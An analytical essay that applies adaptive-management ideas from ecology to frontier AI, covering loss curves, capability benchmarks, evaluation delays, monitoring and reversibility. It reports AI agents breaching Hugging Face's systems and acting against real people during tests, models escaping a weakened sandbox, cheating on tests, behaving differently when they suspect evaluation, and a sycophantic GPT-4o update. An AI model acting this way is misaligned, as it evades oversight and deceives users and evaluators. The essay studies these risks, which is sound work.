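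Some of the uncertainty about frontier AI is about parameters, and developers have good ways to reduce it. One of their steadiest measurements is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Averaging over every token in a test text gives the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower value is better.

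In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this number in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that it would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47 percent.

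Researchers also measure what finished models can do. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and publishes a range around most scores. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored 155.1, with a range of 153.0 to 157.2. GPT-5.3 Codex, from two months later, scored 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. Because these ranges overlap, the difference may not reflect a real improvement, but as with a duck survey, the trend over a year is clear.

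METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimates the horizons while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. Readers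 of METR's chart need to know this, but statisticians can find and correct this sort of flaw with data they already have.

None of these numbers can replace the others. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic as its chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

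### A trend that broke

Measurement can show where a trend stands today, but whether it will continue is a structural question. For example, anyone who had extrapolated from OpenAI's published record at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined for METR the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Two straight lines with a break in February 2026 fit the losses best. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

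The two lines give very different estimates of how much time there is to prepare. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. A safety team that needs a year to develop a new safeguard would finish in time only at the old rate.

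One of at least three proposed explanations is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Pachocki thinks a rush of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Another explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president described the model that arrived around the break, known as Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this view, the company applied a backlog of ordinary human research in a few months and already had plenty of computing power for it. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

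The third is that the measurement is misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. It also raises the concern that the record may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it might explain some of the flat stretch before 2026 but not the drop after it.

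These explanations lead to different predictions, as rival models in adaptive management should. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, and developers without a backlog should show a weaker break or none. If AI is speeding up research, several developers should accelerate and keep accelerating. If the curve is an artifact, a larger test text should change its shape.

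Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve less than two weeks after OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speed-up was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had still been falling steadily before that, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is weak evidence for the catch-up explanation, because the two companies used different test texts and their figures aren't directly comparable.

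Techkoll also reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index showed a break when OpenAI's loss did. METR tentatively suggests this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer chains of reasoning, and OpenAI's models have varied over time in how much of their capability comes from that skill and how much from pretraining.

There is a similar debate about the capability indexes. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist suspects it was the same change OpenAI saw in 2024, reaching Anthropic later. If so,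 each developer got one speed-up, and we shouldn't expect another of the same kind.

To choose between such accounts, Epoch AI fits several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and compares how well each predicts data not used in the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models, on three of its four measures.

Capability trends meet the condition, though learning about them is slower than one would like. Rival models of the trend make different predictions, and each new frontier AI system adds a data point. But there are just thirteen points, few of them come after the break, and outsiders have them only because OpenAI chose to publish them.

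### Copies, reruns and checkpoints

The strongest argument that uncertainty about AI is unusually reducible is that AI systems are software. A developer can give a thousand identical copies of a model the same task, then change one word and repeat the test, whereas nobody can rerun the 1995 duck season under different rules.

Repeated trials deal very well with parameter uncertainty. If a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 0.3 percent. Three million trials without a failure would put it below one in a million. Few ecologists get samples of that size. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the trials, and even a 0.3 percent failure rate may be too high, because the model could still fail 3,000 times a day if users gave it a million such tasks daily.

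AI researchers can also separate the effects of past changes that happened together by testing them in new combinations. Training data and model designs both improved from 2019 to 2025, so the historical record couldn't show how much each contributed to progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the public model recipe and the public data collection from each year, trained models using combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Duck biologists can't run this kind of experiment, because they can't combine the rainfall of one decade with the hunting rules of another.

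Developers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and go back to them later. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints. The models covered three designs, two training datasets, and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their behaviour changed in highly consistent patterns during pretraining. Such regularity lets researchers learn about expensive models by studying cheaper ones.

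Both studies are small by frontier standards. Patel and Han's largest runs used a tiny fraction of the computing that goes into a frontier model. Applying such results to the frontier means extrapolating beyond the range they tested, and the fish example shows how that can go wrong. Even so, a developer can train models at several sizes and check whether the pattern holds at each, while few resource managers can run a comparable test.

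People can also affect what researchers are able to learn. In early 2025, an experiment by METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower. That August, METR began a larger experiment in which developers again had to do some of their work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones whom AI helped least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could no longer time the work reliably when developers ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the data were unreliable and redesigned the study. The effect of AI on developers' speed had become harder to measure, and METR can't go back to collect the missing data.

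The model capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

### Models that agree about the present

People who fear a catastrophe from AI mostly worry that a much more capable model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Evidence from current models may not distinguish between the rival hypotheses about this risk at all.

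Suppose two hypotheses each have a weight of 0.5. On the gradual hypothesis, a model's tendency to pursue its own goals grows with its capabilities and shows up early, in small ways that developers can notice and correct. On the threshold hypothesis, a model behaves well until it judges that misbehaviour could succeed. If a developer has corrected today's model until both hypotheses predict good behaviour in nearly every test, then good behaviour in those tests leaves both weights at 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same result for ducks when both population models forecast 9 million. A thousand more such tests wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about which hypothesis is right, and their predictions differ only at a level of capability that nobody has observed.

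Fishery managers can let a population grow, watch what happens and reduce it again, but finding out how a more capable AI model behaves means building one. Iterative deployment is a reasonable answer if capabilities grow in small steps and behaviour changes smoothly with them, because each model is then good evidence about the next. If behaviour changes abruptly at some level of capability, the records of all the models below that level will look equally reassuring. Loss curves don't show which of these is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Predicting what a model will do with its capabilities is harder still.

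Misbehaviour sometimes shows up early, which provides useful evidence. This summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that three things researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The incident is strong evidence against any hypothesis that such goals appear only in contrived laboratory settings. It also gives the gradual hypothesis some support, because people saw the problem while they could still stop it. It is much weaker evidence about agents that are better at hiding, and the panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan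 around them.

The panel has 40 members from all regions of the world. They could assess what had happened and what was wrong with current practice, but their brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is sensible, but it leaves the probability of the worst outcome, the most important number in any release decision, without an agreed value.

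New data won't necessarily lead observers to agree. Readers of OpenAI's chart all had the same thirteen points, but within days one saw a striking acceleration, another an overdue catch-up and a third a possible artifact. Each reading can be reasonable, given what that reader believed beforehand. Duck managers avoid much of this by agreeing in advance how much a given count should change their views. People who disagree about AI catastrophe have seldom written down in this way what they expect to see and how much it would change their minds.

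Safeguards against a loss of control are also hard to test for the same reason as the thinned forest, because the only full test is the event they are meant to prevent. Unlike the town, developers can stage that event by giving a model what looks like a chance to deceive its supervisors or escape their control, and they can repeat the exercise thousands of times under slightly different conditions. The gradual and threshold hypotheses predict different behavior when a model has such a chance, so these exercises can help distinguish between them, provided that the model believes the chance is real.

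## Does monitoring show the truth in time?

An exercise is bad monitoring if the model recognizes it as a test. Resource managers dealt with bad monitoring long before AI developers did. The Interior Department's guide requires monitoring to be accurate enough to tell rival hypotheses apart and to produce results before the next decision.

### Error, bias and delay

Poor monitoring can slow learning down. Williams and colleagues warn that it can also produce misleading evidence, which is worse because it supports the wrong policy. In the earlier duck example, model A predicts 8 million birds and model B predicts 10 million. If B is right, any count below 9 million shifts weight to the wrong model. That happens in about 16 percent of years with a standard error of 1 million, and in about 37 percent with a standard error of 3 million.

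Random errors like these cancel out over enough years, but bias doesn't. If the crews miss a fifth of the birds every year, they will count about 8 million when there are 10 million. The weight on model A then rises from 0.5 to 0.88 after one year and to more than 0.99 after three, so consistent data leaves the managers nearly certain of the wrong model. Extra flights wouldn't help if every flight missed the same fifth, which is why the duck program sends ground crews to check part of the route.

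Delay is a separate problem. Ducks breed every spring, so the effect of one hunting season shows up in time for a later one. A forest may take decades to respond, and by then the agency has made many more decisions without the answer. Gregory and colleagues point out two other problems with waiting. Outside influences have more time to distort the results, and late benefits count for less, because planners typically discount future benefits by 3 to 6 percent a year. At 4 percent, a benefit of 100 is worth 89 today if it arrives in three years and 31 if it arrives in thirty. Managers can learn some of the answer sooner by checking their models along the way, since a model that forecasts the forest in 2075 also forecasts it in 2030.

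How soon monitoring must produce results depends on how fast the system changes. The Interior guide rules out adaptive management where the system changes faster than anyone can survey it, because the data would be out of date by the time managers made a decision. Evaluators of frontier AI often get results within days, far sooner than foresters do, but the models they study can be out of date within months, whereas mallards are much the same today as they were in 1995.

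### Tests that wear out

A test can distinguish AI models only while some of them do better on it than others. When every model scores near zero, or every model gets full marks, the result doesn't help compare them, just as a duck count doesn't help choose between two population models that both predicted it.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in March. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans could solve all the test's environments and that frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

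The 100 percent score came from a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent, so a developer that had run only the standard version would have underestimated what its model could do by about 30 points.

Something similar happened this year to the simulated company networks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, uses to measure hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the history. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. AISI then made a much harder one, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in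 all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, and its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), makes clear that the results do not reflect public use. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Both models always beat the network, so their success rates can't show which is stronger. Time and cost still can, at least for now. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

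A test that no longer measures ability reliably becomes dangerous when people keep using it. SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix problems in real software, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared in February that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which pushes scores up, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which pushes scores down. The benchmark still produces a precise-looking percentage, but it is hard to tell whether that percentage is too high or too low, or by how much.

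Developers have the same trouble with the tests that inform their own safety decisions. According to one security blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated. Anthropic still rated that risk low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

### Results that arrive after the next model

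Outside evaluators often publish after the decision their work might have informed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concerns the models that Anthropic had on 15 July.

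| Subject | Dates that the evidence covers | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability (Constantin) | 10–13 November | 1 December | 18 days |
| AI agents inside four developers (METR) | 16 February–16 March | May | about 2 months |
| Automated research with Anthropic's models (METR) | 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |

An ecologist would consider all of these gaps short. But Anthropic had published the system card for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September, so METR's November findings were already about an older generation. At the pace METR has measured for OpenAI since February, most of the fall in pretraining loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would happen within sixteen weeks.

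Developers can get test results earlier than publication dates suggest. AISI finished testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before the launch, so the results existed in time for the release decision, although the public saw them about two weeks later. Developers can also run their own tests on every checkpoint. The delay mostly affects outsiders, such as regulators, customers and rival laboratories, who have to judge a release from evidence about the previous model.

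Studies of people take longer, and more computing power doesn't shorten them much. METR's first study of how AI affects experienced programmers tested the tools of early 2025, and its follow-up became unreliable before it could produce a second result.

Evaluators also sometimes have to stop testing. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The pause was the right decision, but AISI went without results from those evaluations for several weeks.

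### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Accuracy is harder to judge than speed, because it takes someone who can compare the measurements with the truth. The nearest thing so far is an outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, which are reasons its monitoring might have missed something. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

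METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

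METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but that doesn't show that a more capable successor will be safe.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

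This doubt matters because, as with a release test, the value of a "low risk" verdict depends heavily on how often the methods miss high risk. Suppose a developer's methods give that verdict 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 90 percent sure of low risk beforehand should be about 91 percent sure after hearing the verdict. If the methods gave the wrong verdict for only 10 percent of high-risk models, the same verdict would raise confidence to about 99 percent. These figures are made up, and METR put no number on how often Anthropic's methods would fail.

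Anthropic gave METR much better access for the work METR published in November on the automation of AI research. That work is about a threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning, which in adaptive management would be a trigger. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Duck managers setting a season can look up the number of mallards and see which rule applies, whereas an outside team with extensive non-public data couldn't say for certain whether the models had crossed the threshold.

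More data might settle the question, but some of the difficulty is in interpreting the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason if one worries about an AI race, but the redactions also prevent other scientists from checking the interpretation, which they can do with a duck count.

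In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on these assessments but was writing for herself, argues that the whole field is at an early stage and has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

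### When the subject notices the survey

Ducks do not behave differently because they think they are being counted, but recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

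*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The same article reports that Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Anthropic may have fixed most of the problem, but the newer model may also behave better when it suspects a test, in which case the drop overstates the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3 percent while apparently voicing less suspicion that it was being tested, which is some evidence that the improvement is real but doesn't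 rule out the other explanation.

Suspicion of this kind can bias a test, just as missing a fifth of the ducks biases a survey. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96 percent of the 1,000 clean trials that put its failure rate below about 0.3 percent. In the worst case, its behaviour in those trials is no guide to its behaviour elsewhere. That leaves only 40 useful trials, and 40 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 7 percent. Most models probably don't behave that differently under observation. But until researchers know how large the difference is, running more of the same trials will mostly make the estimate more precise without correcting any bias.

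Developers also monitor models in use, outside of tests. A common method is to have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans, and block harmful actions before they happen. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that people still poorly understand how well many of these monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

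AISI has tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in the frontier models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The equivalent for the Fish and Wildlife Service would be a duck survey that got less accurate every year while the decisions that relied on it got more important.

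### Common faults and rare ones

Many kinds of AI failure are still easier to monitor than ecosystems. The duck program relies on questionnaires and wings sent in by mail, but a company that hosts a model can record every request and answer. It can also test a model before anyone uses it, whereas biologists can't try out a hunting season in advance. Repeating a test is also cheap, since a successful run on AISI's hardest network cost less than many people spend on a weekend away.

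How well monitoring works depends mainly on how common the failure is. If a fault occurs independently with probability p each time someone uses a model, it takes about 3/p uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that spoils one conversation in a thousand therefore has about a 95 percent chance of turning up within 3,000 conversations, which a popular product may have within minutes. Users also complain about ordinary product faults such as wrong answers, crashes and annoying habits, so developers get the feedback well before the next model. For these faults, developers meet both halves of the condition about as well as anyone does.

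Monitoring also works fairly well for attempts at misuse. Many people try, their requests leave a record on the developer's servers, and new attempts often resemble old ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. But the logs help only if somebody checks them properly. According to the security blogger, Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for harmful use, and the company retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Open-weight models have no such logs, because the developer can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

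A monitor finds only some of what it looks for, so a count of detected cases is a minimum. AISI built an automated monitor to measure how often models cheat on its tests, refined it to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cheating that staff had found by hand. It still describes the resulting figures as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80 percent of cheating and flags 2 percent of runs, the true rate is about 2.5 percent. The 80 percent is the weak point in this calculation because it comes from cases that people were able to find.

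Monitoring is least likely to give an early and accurate warning of rare, severe failures, which need one most. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100 million uses, it takes about 300 million uses to be fairly confident of seeing a case, and the first case seen may already have done the damage. Developers stage tests to make the triggering situation more common than it is in ordinary use, but a model may behave differently if it suspects a test, and that concern is greatest in staged tests.

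Effects on society are hard to monitor because they are slow and many other things are going on at the same time. Gregory and colleagues advise managers to check whether background trends might obscure the results of a trial. For questions such as how AI affects wages, schooling or public trust, there is little to observe except background trends. Nearly everyone has access to AI at once, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and by the time a good study of one model's effects comes out, people will be using another. A developer's logs can show that a student asked for help with an essay, but not whether the student can write one without help two years later.

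## Can mistakes be undone?

A manager who spots a mistake in time must also be able to correct it. Williams and colleagues warn against using adaptive management when a decision comes only once, such as whether to remove a dam from a large river, or when the people affected couldn't accept the worst outcome, such as the extinction of a very rare species.

A decision that can be made only once is a different problem from harm that can't be undone. Removing a dam may turn out well, and the damage may be modest if it doesn't, but the agency has no later decision on that river to improve. An agency that wipes out a species may still have hundreds of decisions to make about logging and water, and it will probably make them better, but the species is gone. Frontier AI developers have little trouble with the first problem, because they release new models every few months. People disagree about the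 second, and the disagreement began well before modern AI.

### What trial and error requires

Engineers usually make a machine safer by building it, finding out how it fails and building a better one. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, Häfele (1973) argued that nobody can learn reactor safety this way, because the consequences of an accident would reach too far. He wrote that every country is "too small for that," and eventually even the globe.

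Reactor engineers deal with this by testing the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately. But to conclude from these tests that the plant is safe, they have to assume something about how the parts will affect one another, which the tests don't check. If they test the whole plant instead, the result depends on so many particular circumstances that a success shows little more than that one device worked at one time and place.

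Extra layers of safety equipment can reduce the chance of failure below any chosen level, but never to zero. Häfele called the remaining risk "hypotheticality". People can argue about what would happen in such unlikely failures, but experience can't settle the argument. He thought this partly explained why the public debate about reactors seemed so strange and unreal.

Häfele had worked for years on the side of those promoting reactors, and he proposed judging the remaining risk against the risks of other energy sources and those people already live with. A plant's routine operation exposed people to less than 5 millirem of radiation a year, compared with about 120 from natural sources. The comparison is useful for routine radiation because natural radiation provides a baseline, but there is no such baseline for an accident that nobody has seen or an AI system more capable than any person.

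Reactors have since melted down at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and people survived to study both accidents, so Häfele probably overstated how much a single failure would destroy. But he was right that failures would be a poor way to learn. Bergen (2017) points out in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* that meltdowns are too rare to provide much data, so the risk remains uncertain after more than six decades of nuclear power.

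Ecologists had the same worry about living systems. Holling (1974), in *Notes Towards a Science of Ecological Management*, credited trial and error with phenomenal increases in the production of food and fibre. Managers could get by with little knowledge of ecosystems as long as a failed trial did minor damage and they could still try something else. Holling thought trial and error had worked because the ecosystems were resilient, meaning they could absorb a lot of disturbance before their behaviour fundamentally changed.

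Resilience can run out without anyone noticing. A lake that receives a little more fertilizer from the surrounding farms every year may stay clear for decades because its plants and animals absorb the extra nutrients, but its ability to recover shrinks. Then a hot summer like many the lake has survived before turns it murky, and cutting the fertilizer back to last year's level doesn't clear it. Holling argued that managers get no signal of the shrinking resilience, because they see only ordinary ups and downs until the lake turns murky.

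In *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, Clark, Jones and Holling (1979) argued that blind trial and error works well in a system that always returns to the same state. In a system with several stable states, however, a policy can look successful for years until the system comes near a boundary between states, where a small push has a large effect. Management can itself move that boundary closer. They thought the main danger was that a long record of success would leave an institution too rigid to respond when conditions changed. Following Häfele, they also warned that society's trials had grown so large that it could no longer tolerate the errors.

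Under the threshold hypothesis, an AI model behaves well until misbehaviour could succeed, so a growing record of well-behaved releases provides no evidence of where that threshold lies.

Clark and colleagues preferred to make dangerous mistakes in a computer simulation. They worked with officials in New Brunswick, Canada, on the spruce budworm, an insect that strips and kills fir and spruce trees. The officials initially wanted to reduce the stock of standing timber to a more profitable level. The simulation showed that the stock was already drastically depleted, and that every workable long-term policy involved cutting less, growing more or both. The officials learned that their goal was wrong without cutting down the remaining forest, and they changed it. This approach depends on a good model of the system, and ecologists had been studying the budworm intensively since the late 1940s.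 Nobody has comparable records of AI systems more capable than the people supervising them.

The fullest statement of what trial and error requires is in the book that introduced the term "adaptive management". In its first chapter, Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, list four minimum conditions:

1. Ideally, the experiment doesn't destroy the experimenter. At the least, somebody survives to learn from it.
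2. It doesn't change the environment irreversibly.
3. The experimenter is able to start again after a failure.
4. The experimenter is willing to.

The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it can be met even if the experimenter is lost, as long as others remain. For example, a space agency that loses a crew still meets it.

Holling and colleagues wrote that society was finding these conditions harder to meet, and gave nuclear plants as their example. Engineers can test a plant's parts until they break, but they can't do that to the whole plant, let alone to the plant together with its operators, its surroundings and anyone who might sabotage it.

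Holling and colleagues wanted policies that would let trial and error work again. They did not conclude that people should stop acting until they know more, and they thought that trying to eliminate the unknown would only produce tighter controls based on an illusion of knowledge. Holling's 1974 term for what they wanted was "safe-fail". A safe-fail design is supposed to make failures survivable, whereas a fail-safe design is supposed to prevent them.

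Their fourth condition, willingness, is the easiest to forget. Holling and colleagues observed that errors that are reversible in principle often become irreversible in practice because of the money and prestige already invested. People would rather try to correct a mistake than admit it and accept the loss, and correcting it means more investment, more controls and fewer options later.

### How much a second try is worth

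A simple calculation shows the value of being able to stop. Suppose an action has a 0.9 probability of being good and a 0.1 probability of being bad, and the only way to find out which is to try it. Each time the action is taken, it gains 10 if it is good and loses L if it is bad. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

With a single chance to act, trying is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × L = 9 − 0.1L

so it pays only if L is below 90.

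Now give the manager two rounds. If the first goes well, the manager repeats the action and gains 20 in all. If it goes badly, the manager loses L and stops. Trying is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × L = 18 − 0.1L

and it pays as long as L is below 180. The ability to learn has doubled the loss that the manager can reasonably risk. A manager who can't stop after a bad first round would lose L twice, which makes the value 18 − 0.2L and brings the limit back down to 90. So the extra room comes entirely from being able to stop.

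Ten rounds raise the limit to 900, and it may look as though enough rounds would justify any gamble. But this assumes that L stays the same however long the future is. Suppose the bad action destroys something that was yielding b in every round, such as a fishery, and that the loss lasts for all n rounds. Trying is then worth

0.9 × 10n − 0.1 × bn = n × (9 − 0.1b)

This is positive only if b is below 90, whatever n is. A longer future increases the value of a good action and the loss from a ruinous one in the same proportion, so the limit is the same as for a single try. Learning helps a great deal when mistakes do a fixed amount of harm, but not when a mistake destroys the future in which the learning would be used.

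### What AI developers can take back

AI developers can reverse some of their actions in a day and others not at all. Bergen's study of nuclear power gives a good way to sort them. A technology is reversible if people can both stop its further development and spread and undo its undesirable effects. Bergen treats reversibility as a matter of degree that varies with the technology and the setting.

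| Action | Can the developer stop the spread? | Can people undo the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model internally | Yes, if it stays contained | Usually there are few |
| Releasing a hosted model | Yes, quickly | Partly |
| Publishing open weights | No | Partly, by defending against misuse |
| Losing control of a capable system | Only if it can't resist | Perhaps not |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented reversal of a hosted model, the withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing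 instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was complete less than a week after the release began.

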